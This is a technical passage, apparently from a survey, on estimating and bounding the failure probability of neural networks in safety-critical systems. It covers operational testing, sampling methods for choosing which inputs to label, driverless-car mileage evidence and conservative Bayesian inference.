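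A high score can indicate a problem with the network. If the bins cover ratios from 0 to 2, half of them are at or above the limit, so a score above 50% means the network has broken a limit at least once. The score measures how widely the tester has searched, and the violations found are a separate result. Estimating how often the network produces unsafe pulses would require running it on images from cameras that patients wear. The harm to patients would also depend on the device's other safeguards, which can reduce or block unsafe pulses before they reach the tissue.

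### Predicting the failure probability of unseen models

A criterion meant to support safety claims would have to be validated differently. Researchers would need many networks and an estimate of each one's $\lambda$ under a stated operational profile. They would also run a separate test suite on each network and record the coverage score, the number of tests and the accuracy. They would then use some of the networks to fit two formulas for predicting $\lambda$, one from the number of tests and the accuracy alone and one that also includes coverage. The criterion would pass if the second formula predicted $\lambda$ better for networks not used in the fitting.

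Comparing coverage with accuracy is essential because accuracy alone can already give a good estimate of the probability of failure. If a network fails on 5% of operational inputs, 1,000 tests drawn from the same distribution estimate that rate with a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points. Coverage would have to reduce that error. It has more room to help if the tests come from a different distribution, or if every network passes every test and they all have the same accuracy.

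Safety claims need upper bounds as well as estimates. Suppose the formula without coverage gives 95% upper bounds for 100 unseen networks, with a typical bound of 0.004, and the true $\lambda$ is at or below the bound for 96 of them. If adding coverage lowers the typical bound to 0.003 and 96 bounds still hold, coverage has improved the bounds. If only 80 hold, the tighter bounds are too low. The researchers would also have to repeat the experiment with test suites built to raise coverage.

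NLC would perform poorly in this experiment because rescaling a layer changes the score but not $\lambda$. Percentage scores have a common scale, although that doesn't make them good predictors. A larger obstacle is the number of operational inputs needed to check the predictions. Estimating a $\lambda$ of 0.001 with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100,000 inputs per network, and a $\lambda$ of one in a million takes about 100 million. Researchers could run the experiment on networks that fail fairly often, but they would need a further argument to apply the result to networks that rarely fail.

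## Statistical testing on operational samples

A random sample from the operational profile gives an estimate of the failure probability $\lambda$ without any coverage score, and even a sample with no failures gives an upper bound. But this approach takes a lot of work, because the number of tests needed is inversely proportional to the bound, and with neural networks a person often has to label every input.

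### What a probabilistic claim requires

Li and colleagues describe a hospital that plans to classify MRI images as malignant or benign using a network that a foreign supplier trained on the supplier's own data. The hospital might want to claim, with 95% confidence, that the network misclassifies at most one image in 1,000.

A statistical test first needs a definition of failure. A missed tumour is worse than a false alarm, so each may need its own bound. The unit for measuring failures depends on how the system is used. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, recommend a failure rate over time for a system that controls a process continuously, and a probability of failure per demand for one that acts only in emergencies, such as a reactor's shutdown system. They suggest a rate per flight for flight controls, which are most likely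 to fail dangerously at take-off and landing.

The test images must also be in the same proportions as those the hospital will see. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives the example of a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who picks 900 cats and 100 dogs measures 94% accuracy, while one who picks 100 cats and 900 dogs measures 86%. Germany has about three dogs for every four cats, so the accuracy there is 90.7%. Either tester could have calculated that figure by weighting the results for cats by 4/7 and those for dogs by 3/7, but would have needed to know the two frequencies. Wiesbrock therefore goes on to build probability models of operational design domains.

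The oracle must be right. For some MRI images, only a biopsy can settle the diagnosis, and if a radiologist overlooks the same faint tumours as the network, the test counts those failures as successes. The draws must also be independent, so twenty images of one patient don't count as twenty separate tests. The network must stay the same throughout. Littlewood and Strigini argue that after a repair, the only way to be confident that it introduced no new fault is another long run without failures. Retraining can change weights throughout a network, so the old version's successes don't automatically count for the new one.

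Finally, the hospital should choose the confidence level and the rule for ending the test before it starts.

### The zero-failure rule

A network with failure probability $p$ passes $n$ independent tests with probability $(1-p)^n$. To claim that $\lambda$ is at most $p$ with confidence $1-\alpha$, the assessor needs enough tests to make such a lucky run no more likely than $\alpha$:

$$(1-p)^n\le\alpha\quad\Longrightarrow\quad n\ge\frac{\ln\alpha}{\ln(1-p)}$$

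The inequality changes direction because $\ln(1-p)$ is negative. For a bound of 1 in 10,000 at 95% confidence, $\ln 0.05$ is −2.9957 and $\ln 0.9999$ is −0.000100005. Their ratio is 29,955.8, so the assessor needs 29,956 tests without a failure. When $p$ is small, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost equal to $-p$, so the assessor needs roughly $3/p$ tests for 95% confidence and $4.6/p$ for 99%.

One failure does not rule out the claim, but it makes the claim more expensive. The assessor now has to make it unlikely that a network with failure probability $p$ would produce either no failures or one:

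$$(1-p)^n+np(1-p)^{n-1}\le\alpha$$

| Bound on $\lambda$ | Tests with no failure, 95% confidence | Tests with one failure, 95% confidence | Tests with no failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | about 4,740 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 46,050 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 4.6 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 4.6 billion |

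If exactly one of the 29,956 planned tests fails and the assessor runs no more after completing them, the bound on the probability of failure weakens from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 6,300.

Extending a test after a failure lowers its confidence level, because a bad network gets a second chance to pass. Suppose a tester runs 29,956 tests and accepts the network if none fails, but if one fails, continues to 47,400 in total and accepts the network if no other does. A network with a failure probability of exactly 1 in 10,000 passes the first stage 5% of the time and the second another 2.6% of the time, so the procedure has a confidence level of about 92%, not 95%.

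Good networks can also fail the test. If the true failure probability is 1 in 100,000, a tenth of what the claim allows, the chance of at least one failure in 29,956 tests is about 26%. A developer who wants to be fairly sure of passing needs either a network far better than the target or a longer test that allows some failures.

### When the target is one in a billion

Regulators require some systems in civil aircraft to have fewer than $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini defend this limit as reasonable. In a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, a system that fails at this rate has about a 10% chance of causing at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many other critical systems. By the zero-failure rule, however, 95% confidence that a system meets the limit requires three billion hours of operation without a failure.

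In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to see the first failure. They assumed a failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour mission, which gives a mean time to failure of about ten billion hours. Testing would take over a million years with one unit and 114 years with ten thousand units in parallel. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second receives 360,000 in ten hours, so to meet the same requirement it may fail on no more than about three in $10^{15}$ inputs.

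Testing faster than real time helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently. If a system received one input a month and a computer could test each in a tenth of a second, the expected test would take 16 days. But a flight-control system receives ten inputs a second or more, and systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one.

Repairing the program as failures appear and extrapolating from its improvement does not help much either. Littlewood and Strigini followed one command and control system through 130 failures. After the 40th, the total test time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure, and after the 130th it was 70 times. Testers find the frequent faults early, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves the program less. Butler and Finelli extended the trend from another experiment and estimated that a program would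 need 23 repairs to meet the aviation target, and that finding the last fault would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini also give a simple rule for an observer with no prior knowledge. After $t_0$ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another $t$ hours is

$$R(t)=\frac{t_0}{t_0+t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 hours will also be failure-free. Much higher confidence requires reasons from outside the test, such as prior evidence about the design.

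Littlewood and Strigini (2011) returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, but the doubt was now whether the oracle and the test equipment were completely trustworthy. The targets had also become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor had to fail on no more than one demand in a billion, compared with one in ten million for the earlier Sizewell B. Littlewood and Strigini also corrected the common misreading that they had set a fixed limit of $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$ on what testing can establish. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for.

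### What road mileage has established

Driving is a more promising case because the benchmark is human drivers, who are much less reliable than aircraft systems. The United States has about 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is about three deaths per ten million hours, or about 300 times the aviation limit.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, Kalra and Paddock asked how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, gives the best-known result, that 275 million miles without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that the cars' death rate is no higher than 1.09 per 100 million miles. This is the zero-failure rule applied to miles instead of tests. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour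 would take over 12 years to cover that distance. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before the cars went on sale.

Since then Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has driven nearly that distance in commercial service. Waymo's *Safety Impact* page compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. Up to March 2026, its cars had driven 220.6 million miles without a human driver. The crash counts below were calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo published, and the intervals were calculated from those counts using Waymo's stated method, an exact Poisson calculation.

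| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo crashes per million miles (95% interval) | Human benchmark per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 156 | 0.71 (0.60 to 0.83) | 3.91 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 66 | 0.30 (0.23 to 0.38) | 1.68 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.014 (0.003 to 0.040) | 0.23 |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's vehicles had driven more than 270 million miles, with 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark and 95% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death. At Waymo's latest benchmark of 0.21 of these serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had about 57 over that distance. A 95% reduction leaves about three, so the 95% interval for Waymo's serious-crash rate is 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles.

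For all three outcomes, the whole interval lies far below the human rate. Showing a difference took much less driving for the more common outcomes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that an earlier comparison, at 7.1 million miles, found 80% fewer injury crashes. At the human rate of 0.21 serious crashes per million miles, human drivers would have had only one or two over that distance, too few to draw a conclusion about serious crashes.

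Individual cities still have this problem. In Atlanta, Waymo (2026) reports no serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 1.2. If the cars were as dangerous as human drivers, there would still be a 30% chance of seeing none. In Austin, human drivers would have had about 2.7 over the mileage up to March, and the chance of a clean record would be 7%. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had nearly eight and the chance is below 0.1%, so the clean record there is strong evidence of a lower rate of serious crashes. The data are also inconclusive for some types of crash. Waymo's cars were in eight head-on collisions that set off an airbag, compared with a benchmark of 11, which is not a statistically significant difference.

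Waymo's 270 million miles are not yet enough to estimate its death rate reliably. The published category combines deaths with serious injuries, and at the national rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would barely support the claim that the cars are no worse than average. Measuring a death rate at the national level to within 20% would take about 96 deaths and 8.8 billion miles. At Waymo's current pace of just over four million miles a week, that is about 40 years of driving.

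The comparison has weaknesses besides sample size. Many human crashes are never reported to police. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for this, based on a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. No similar estimate exists for airbag crashes, so that benchmark is probably too low. The benchmarks adjust for where in each city the cars drive but not for the time of day. They also exclude freeways, and Quartz (2026) cites analysts who note that the cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance.

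Waymo produced these figures itself, although federal regulators receive the underlying crash reports. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety independently compared about 50 million miles of Waymo driving from 2021 to 2024 with human driving. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the institute found that Waymo had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Insurance data are consistent with the overall result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of 25.3 million miles with 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

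These results are good grounds for believing that the fleet has been safer than human drivers where it operates, but they do not bound the failure probability of any one network. The counts include crashes that other drivers caused and leave out network errors that the rest of the car corrected. The miles also come from many versions of the software, so the latest version has driven far fewer miles than the total.

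### Choosing which inputs to label

Operational inputs are often much cheaper to collect than to label, so several groups have tried to estimate $\lambda$ from fewer labels by carefully choosing which inputs to label from a large unlabelled pool.

The basic technique is stratified sampling. The tester divides the pool into cells, which statisticians call strata, labels a random sample from each, and weights the results by the size of the stratum. If stratum $j$ makes up a share $P_j$ of the pool and the network fails on $f_j$ of the $n_j$ inputs labelled there, the estimate is

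$$\hat\lambda=\sum_j P_j\,\frac{f_j}{n_j}$$

Suppose a network is confident about 80% of the images in a pool and fails on 1% of those. It is unsure about the other 20% and fails on 31% of them. The overall failure rate is 7%. If a tester labels 200 images chosen at random, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. Labeling 160 confident images and 40 unsure ones, in proportion to the pool, lowers the standard error to 1.6 points. The best split is 92 confident images and 108 unsure ones, which lowers it to 1.2 points. This split includes more unsure images because their results vary more. Random sampling would need about 440 labels for the same precision.

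A typical sample of this kind might contain 1 failure among the 92 and 33 among the 108. The raw failure rate of 17% is far too high because the tester deliberately took so many difficult images. The weighted estimate is 0.8 × 1/92 + 0.2 × 33/108, or 7%.

Li and colleagues used a network's own confidence scores to choose which test images to label. On three digit-recognition networks tested under the same conditions as in training, the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) was 20% to 38% of that for random sampling. They then trained networks on data with two labels swapped, such as 8 and 0, and tested them on correctly labelled images. The variance was about three to four times that of random sampling, because the networks gave wrong answers with high confidence on many images and the method selected few high-confidence images for labelling.

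They got more reliable results from the neurons in the last hidden layer, which feed directly into the network's answer. Their method, cross-entropy sampling, divides each neuron's range of outputs into 20 sections and records what share of the pool falls into each. It then looks for a small sample with nearly the same shares. For $m$ neurons and $K$ sections, it minimises

$$-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{z=1}^{K}P_S^{\,i}(z)\,\log P_T^{\,i}(z)$$

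where $P_S^{\,i}(z)$ is the share of the pool for which neuron $i$ falls in section $z$, and $P_T^{\,i}(z)$ is the same share for the sample. The program starts with 30 random inputs. It then draws 300 random groups of five, adds the group that gives the lowest value, and repeats until it reaches the labelling budget.

In 20 experiments with digits, photographs and steering, the variance was 38% to 71% of that for random sampling. In most cases the tester therefore needed about half as many labels. The method also worked on networks trained with swapped labels, on road scenes with altered lighting and on blurred photographs. The gain was smallest for the most accurate digit-reading network, which was right 98.7% of the time.

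Multisection coverage also divides neurons' outputs into sections, but it counts a section that one input in a million reaches the same as one that half of all inputs reach. Li and colleagues show that maximising coverage corresponds to their method if every combination of sections is assumed to be equally common. Replacing that assumption with the frequencies in the operational pool makes the same activations useful for assessment, because they help testers choose a representative sample. The evidence about $\lambda$ still comes from the labels.

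### Looking for failures without biasing the estimate

When a network is accurate, a representative sample contains few failures and so gives developers little to repair. *Operation is the hardest teacher* (Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, 2021) presents DeepEST, a method meant to use one set of labels for both assessment and repair. DeepEST favours inputs that the network is likely to get wrong, then corrects its estimate of the failure probability for that bias.

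The correction is an old one from survey statistics, the Hansen-Hurwitz estimator. Suppose the pool contains $N$ inputs and each of $n$ draws picks input $i$ with a known probability $\pi_i$. With $z_i=1$ for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimate is

$$\hat\lambda=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{z_i}{\pi_i}$$

A failure counts as a quarter of a failure if its input was four times as likely to be picked as under random sampling, and as five failures if its input was a fifth as likely. On average, these weights exactly offset the uneven selection, provided that every input that could fail has some chance of being picked.

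DeepEST adapts as it goes. The first draw is random. After that, it makes 80% of its draws by favouring inputs that look suspicious, because the network is unsure of them or because their activations are far from those of the training data. These draws depend on what the sample already contains. The other 20% are random, in case the suspicions are misplaced. If $q_{k,i}$ is the probability of picking input $i$ at step $k$, that step gives the estimate

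$$\hat\lambda_k=\frac{1}{N}\left(\sum_{j\in s_k}y_j+\frac{y_i}{q_{k,i}}\right)$$

where $s_k$ is the set of inputs already labelled and $y$ is 1 for a failure. The first term counts failures already found, and the second estimates how many remain in the rest of the pool. The final estimate is the average over all steps.

Guerriero and colleagues tested the method on five networks with 200 labels each and repeated every run 30 times. The table compares random sampling with the version of DeepEST that combines confidence and distance. Relative precision is the mean squared error of random sampling divided by that of DeepEST, so a value above 1 means DeepEST had the lower error.

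| Network and images | Failures found, random | Failures found, DeepEST | Relative precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNet5, digits | 1.9 | 11.9 | 7.9 |
| LeNet-5, digits | 2.8 | 24.1 | 16.8 |
| ConvNet12, photographs, 10 classes | 37.9 | 70.8 | 2.8 |
| VGG16, photographs, 10 classes | 12.6 | 24.9 | 0.5 |
| VGG16, photographs, 100 classes | 57.3 | 108.7 | 0.7 |

DeepEST found more failures on every network, but its estimates were better on only three of the five. A version that relied on confidence alone found even more failures, including 65 of the 132 in the pool for LeNet-5, but it was less precise than random sampling on all five networks. An assessor, who needs a precise estimate of the failure probability, should not accept this lower precision, though a developer mainly interested in repairs might.

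Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo (2024), in *DeepSample*, compared eight sampling methods on eleven networks, with 50 to 800 labels. Stratified sampling was among the three most precise methods in 22 of the 24 comparisons they summarised, and simple random sampling was in 12. Neither DeepEST nor cross-entropy sampling made the top three in the rankings for classifiers, although cross-entropy sampling did well on steering.

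Some of the more aggressive methods occasionally produced very bad estimates when a network failed on an input that looked safe, because the correction gives such a failure a very large weight. Suppose the method picks inputs in proportion to the network's doubt, which averages 0.1 over the pool, and one of 200 draws reveals a failure on an input with a doubt of 0.001. That failure counts as 100 failures and adds 50 percentage points to the estimated failure rate. If no draw picks such an input, the estimate is too low, and the tester cannot tell this from the sample. Random sampling weights all inputs equally, so it is a sensible choice for anyone who doubts the confidence scores.

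These experiments used networks that fail on between 1% and 43% of inputs. The gains may disappear at the much lower failure rates that safety claims concern. Suppose a better network passes all 200 tests on images from the earlier pool, where 80% of images are confident. If the tester chose the images at random, the 95% upper bound on $\lambda$ is 1.5%. If the tester chose 92 confident images and 108 unsure ones, the bound is 2.6%, because 92 successes allow a higher failure rate among the confident 80% of the pool. This split gave the better estimate earlier, but here it gives a weaker guarantee than random sampling unless the tester has independent grounds to believe that confident answers rarely fail. Even a method that halved the number of labels would still need 1.5 billion of them to establish a bound of 1 in a billion.

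### When the sample stops matching use

A bound holds for the operational profile that supplied the tests. If use changes so that no input becomes more than $M$ times as likely as before, the new failure probability is at most $M$ times the old one:

$$\lambda_{new}=\sum_x Op_{new}(x)\,I(x)\ \le\ M\sum_x Op(x)\,I(x)=M\lambda$$

A company that tested a driving network with 5% night scenes and now expects 20% can multiply its bound on the failure probability by four, as long as the mix of scenes within day and within night stays the same. But if 1% of the new inputs are of a kind absent from the old profile, the network could fail on all of them, and a bound of 1 in 10,000 would become roughly 1 in 100.

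Changes much smaller than a move to a new country can reduce a network's accuracy. When Li and colleagues reduced the resolution of a set of photographs, the accuracy of one large network fell from 75.9% to 68.8%. The DeepSample paper cites Recht and colleagues, who found that networks did 3% to 15% worse on newly collected images than on the standard test set for the same task. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. The practical answer is to keep sampling after deployment and label a new sample when the profile changes, so cheaper labelling is valuable even when it cannot reach an extreme target.

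Label errors also limit what these tests can show. If the oracle misses one failure in five, regardless of its type, 29,956 passes support a bound of 1 in 8,000 instead of 1 in 10,000. The assessor can compensate by running about 37,400 tests. But if the oracle always misses a particular kind of failure, no number of tests will reveal it. False failures are easier to notice. An oracle that wrongly rejects one correct answer in 1,000 will report about 30 of them in 29,956 tests. Rechecking each reported failure removes these, but it doesn't find the failures that the oracle passed.

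Correlated inputs can create the illusion of a large sample. A camera that records 30 frames a second produces 29,956 frames in less than 17 minutes, but nobody would accept 17 minutes of driving as evidence for a bound of 1 in 10,000. Neighbouring frames show almost the same scene, so the network tends to get all of them right or all of them wrong. For clips of $m$ frames in which the results of any two frames have a correlation of $\rho$, survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

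$$n_{eff}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

If 1,000 clips have 30 frames each and the correlation between frames in the same clip is 0.5, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 1,900 independent ones. If the frames in a clip always pass or fail together, they count as only 1,000, and a test with no failures supports an upper bound on the failure probability no better than 0.3%. Clips from the same drive share weather, route and traffic, so the clips may not be independent either. A cautious assessor would pick drives at random, take one clip from each and count each clip as one test.

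## Bayesian arguments that combine prior evidence with failure-free operation

Under the zero-failure rule, any network that passes 29,956 operational tests gets an upper bound of 1 in 10,000 on its probability of failure, with 95% confidence, whether it was carefully verified or carelessly built. Assessors usually know more than the test results, such as how the developers collected their data, what they verified and how similar systems turned out. In a Bayesian argument, they can use this knowledge as prior evidence, and may need fewer tests when that evidence is strong. A safety claim could also include coverage scores as prior evidence of how thoroughly the developers tested.

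### How a convenient prior can mislead

A Bayesian assessor starts with a prior distribution over the possible values of $\lambda$ before the tests. If the true value is $x$, a run of $n$ successes has probability $(1-x)^n$. To apply Bayes' theorem, the assessor multiplies the prior weight of each value by this probability and rescales the weights to add up to 1, which gives the posterior distribution. The assessor's confidence that $\lambda$ is no greater than $p$ is the share of the posterior at or below $p$.

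Evidence about a network is rarely detailed enough to justify a complete prior distribution, so assessors often choose a standard one to express a lack of knowledge. The uniform prior treats all probabilities of failure from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, which some regulatory guidance suggests, puts more weight near 0 and 1. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability of failure is below 1 in 10,000 takes 29,955 successes with the uniform prior and about 19,200, roughly a third fewer, with the Jeffreys prior.

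The choice of prior matters because safety-critical systems seldom provide much failure data. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, point out that mathematically convenient priors suit problems with so much failure data that the prior has little influence.

A prior distribution chosen for convenience can mislead more when it fills gaps in real evidence. Suppose two assessors have evidence that makes them 90% confident that $\lambda$ is at most 0.00001, but doesn't show how to distribute the other 10% over higher values. One assessor spreads it evenly, and the other puts it all just above 0.0001. After 1,000 successes, the first is 99.99% confident that $\lambda$ is at most 0.0001, while the second is only 90.8% confident. The first assessor gave nearly all of the 10% to values such as 0.2 or 0.5, which a few dozen successes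 rule out, and almost none to values such as 0.0002, which would probably produce no failures in 1,000 tests.

### Taking the worst prior

In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports instead of choosing a complete prior. Of the many priors consistent with those beliefs, the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

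In the simplest case, the assessor states one prior belief, that $\lambda$ is at most $\epsilon$ with probability $\theta$, and wants to claim that $\lambda$ is at most $p$, where $p > \epsilon$, after $n$ independent successes. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior weight of each value $x$ of $\lambda$ by $(1-x)^n$. If these products total $A$ for values up to $p$ and $B$ for values above $p$, the posterior confidence in the claim is $A/(A+B)$. The worst prior therefore makes $A$ as small as possible and $B$ as large as possible.

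A share $\theta$ of the prior lies at or below $\epsilon$. Since $(1-x)^n$ falls as $x$ rises, this share adds least to $A$ if all of it sits exactly at $\epsilon$, where it contributes $\theta(1-\epsilon)^n$. The remaining $1-\theta$ lies above $\epsilon$. Any part of it between $\epsilon$ and $p$ would increase $A$, so the worst prior puts none there. It puts everything just above $p$, where it contributes almost $(1-\theta)(1-p)^n$ to $B$, the most it can. The worst-case confidence is therefore

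$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) proves a more general version that also allows for failures during the test.

The formula is easier to use as odds. If $c$ is the worst-case confidence, then

$$\frac{c}{1-c}=\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\left(\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-p}\right)^{n}$$

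If $\theta=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.00001$ and $p=0.0001$, the prior odds are 9 to 1. Reaching 99% confidence means raising the odds to 99 to 1, an 11-fold increase. Each success multiplies the odds by about 1.00009, so this takes about 26,600 successes. If $\theta$ is 0.5 instead, the prior odds are 1 to 1 and must increase 99-fold, which takes about 51,100 successes.

| Prior confidence θ | Successes for 95% | Successes for 99% |
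|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8,300 | 26,600 |
| 0.5 | 32,700 | 51,100 |
| 0.1 | 57,100 | 75,500 |
| Zero-failure rule, no prior | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 99% confidence, the worst-case method requires fewer tests than the zero-failure rule only if $\theta$ is above about 0.61. The comparison is loose because "confidence" has a different meaning in each method, but decision-makers often use both kinds in the same way.

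The number of successes needed also depends on $\epsilon$. With $\theta=0.9$ and a target of 99%, the assessor needs about 24,000 successes if $\epsilon$ is zero, 48,000 if it is 0.00005 and 240,000 if it is 0.00009. The number rises because $\epsilon$ and $p$ are harder to distinguish by testing when they are closer together. For any bound tighter than $\epsilon$, the worst-case confidence is zero however many tests pass, because the stated belief gives no reason to think that $\lambda$ is below $\epsilon$.

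### Possible perfection

Some software is simple enough that it may contain no faults. The assessor can then set $\epsilon$ to zero, so that $\theta$ becomes the probability that the system never fails. Engineers call this possible perfection. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) applies it to the protection system of a nuclear reactor, but not to driverless vehicles, because their machine learning components handle a complex task imperfectly and cannot be expected to be free of faults.

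A belief in perfection also limits the expected value of $\lambda$. After $n$ successes, as Zhao, Robu and colleagues show,

$$E[\lambda]\le\frac{1-\theta}{\theta(n+1)}\left(1-\frac{1}{n+1}\right)^{n}$$

They tried the estimate on a simulated underwater robot that turns valves. The robot had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic failure at each step in poor visibility, but the prior gave a 90% probability that such failures were impossible. After 49 missions the estimate was 3.2 in 100,000, which was still above the true value and therefore conservative. With a prior of 99.9%, the same missions would have given an estimate of about 3 in 10 million, far below the true value, so the method is conservative only if the prior is sound.

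### Predicting future demands, with and without failures

A reactor operator may care less about a bound on $\lambda$ than about whether the system will work the next $m$ times it has to act. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve this problem for any number of stated beliefs about ranges of $\lambda$. After $k$ successes and $r$ failures, they find the smallest value of

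$$\frac{E[\lambda^{r}(1-\lambda)^{k+m}]}{E[\lambda^{r}(1-\lambda)^{k}]}$$

over all the priors that agree with those beliefs. The worst prior again concentrates its probability at a few points, but usually not the same points as for a bound on $\lambda$. Zhao, Salako and colleagues warn that an assessor who takes the worst prior for one question and uses it for another will get an answer that is too optimistic.

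Salako and Muhammad used their result to measure how strong an assumption a uniform prior is. They kept only the probabilities that the uniform prior assigns to three ranges: up to 0.000001, from there to an upper limit $y$, and above $y$. They then calculated how many demands an assessor must observe to claim a 99% probability that the next 46 will all succeed.

| Failures observed | Uniform prior | Worst case, y = 0.0001 | Worst case, y = 0.00001 |
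|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,602 | 46,861 | 40,440 |
| 1 | 9,229 | 52,320 | 62,567 |
| 2 | 13,855 | 75,760 | 86,230 |

All the priors in a row assign the same probability to each stated range. The roughly tenfold difference in the amount of failure-free testing therefore comes from the shape of the uniform curve within those ranges.

One failure can also make a claim impossible to support, no matter how many successes follow. The worst-case prior puts all the probability in the lowest range at $\lambda=0$, where failure is impossible, so a single failure permanently eliminates that probability. If the assessor has stated only that $\lambda$ is probably below some small $\epsilon$, the worst-case probability of future success then stays at zero. To avoid this, the assessor needs evidence for at least three ranges, and the boundary of the second must be low enough to support the claim. For the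 claim in the table, $y$ must be no higher than about 0.0002.

### When the tests may not be independent

The formulas so far assume independent tests. Salako and Zhao allow for doubt about this by giving a probability $\phi$ to the possibility that results are positively correlated, so that failures and successes tend to come in runs. In the worst case, a network with a failure probability just above $p$ either passes every test or fails every one. The probability that it passes is then $1-p$, no matter how long the test lasts. If $\phi$ is no larger than $1-\theta$ and negative correlation is ruled out, the worst-case confidence after $n$ successes is

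$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n+(1-\theta-\phi)(1-p)^n+\phi(1-p)}$$

If the assessor in the earlier example with $\theta=0.9$ has a 1% doubt about independence, confidence rises to 98.1% after about 44,000 successes and then begins to fall. It is 92% after 200,000 successes and 38% after 500,000, and it never reaches 99%. Even a good network that fails once in 100,000 inputs would probably have failed by then, so a flaw in the test becomes a likelier explanation for the unbroken successes. For instance, the inputs may all have been easy, or the oracle may have missed failures.

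Allowing for the possibility that the system is perfect prevents the decline, because a perfect system would also produce an endless run of successes. But confidence still levels off at 98.9% in this example. A few failures can help, because they show that the results are not perfectly correlated. A long enough run of later successes can then bring confidence close to certainty if the prior evidence is strong enough.

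### Autonomous vehicles

Zhao, Salako and colleagues apply the method to driverless cars by treating each mile as a test and a fatal event as a failure. Their benchmark is the American death rate for human drivers, and the developers' goal, $\epsilon$, is a rate 100 times lower. With 90% prior confidence that the cars meet this goal, the assessor needs 69 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers. With 10% prior confidence, the assessor needs 476 million miles, compared with the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated without a prior. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also adopts the method for vehicles, on the grounds that relatively high prior confidence could make the required testing feasible.

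After one death, the assessor needs about 1.6 billion miles in total instead of 69 million, by the formula of Zhao, Salako and colleagues. An assessor with a uniform prior would need about 435 million. Zhao, Salako and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death in $10^{15}$ miles, since a tyre or an engine can always fail. In the worst prior after a death, the favourable 90% of the probability moves to this value, where a death is almost impossible.

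Zhao, Salako and colleagues justify the high figure of 90% in this example by supposing that the car has a separate safety system, not by citing evidence about a neural network. This system can stop the car, uses no machine learning, and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. The assessor would choose $\theta$ by estimating what share of similar systems, similarly verified, proved free of dangerous faults after long use.

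The method also covers software updates. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, and let $\phi$ now be the assessor's probability that the new version is at least as safe. If $\phi$ is 1, the new version needs no miles of its own. If $\phi$ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million, and if $\phi$ is 0.8, more than 170 million. The last figure is higher than the old version needed from scratch, because the assessor had a direct belief about the old version's safety but can only compare the new version with the old. A developer who wants to reuse a network's record after retraining it therefore needs strong evidence that retraining did not make it less safe.

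### The 2020 safety framework for neural networks

Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020), in *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, set out how evidence about a network itself could supply the prior. The argument has two steps. Work done during development gives initial confidence in a bound on $\lambda$, and conservative Bayesian inference then updates that confidence with operational data. To connect development with $\lambda$, they split the failure probability into three parts:

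$$\lambda=(\lambda-\lambda_{best})+(\lambda_{best}-\lambda_{Bayes})+\lambda_{Bayes}$$

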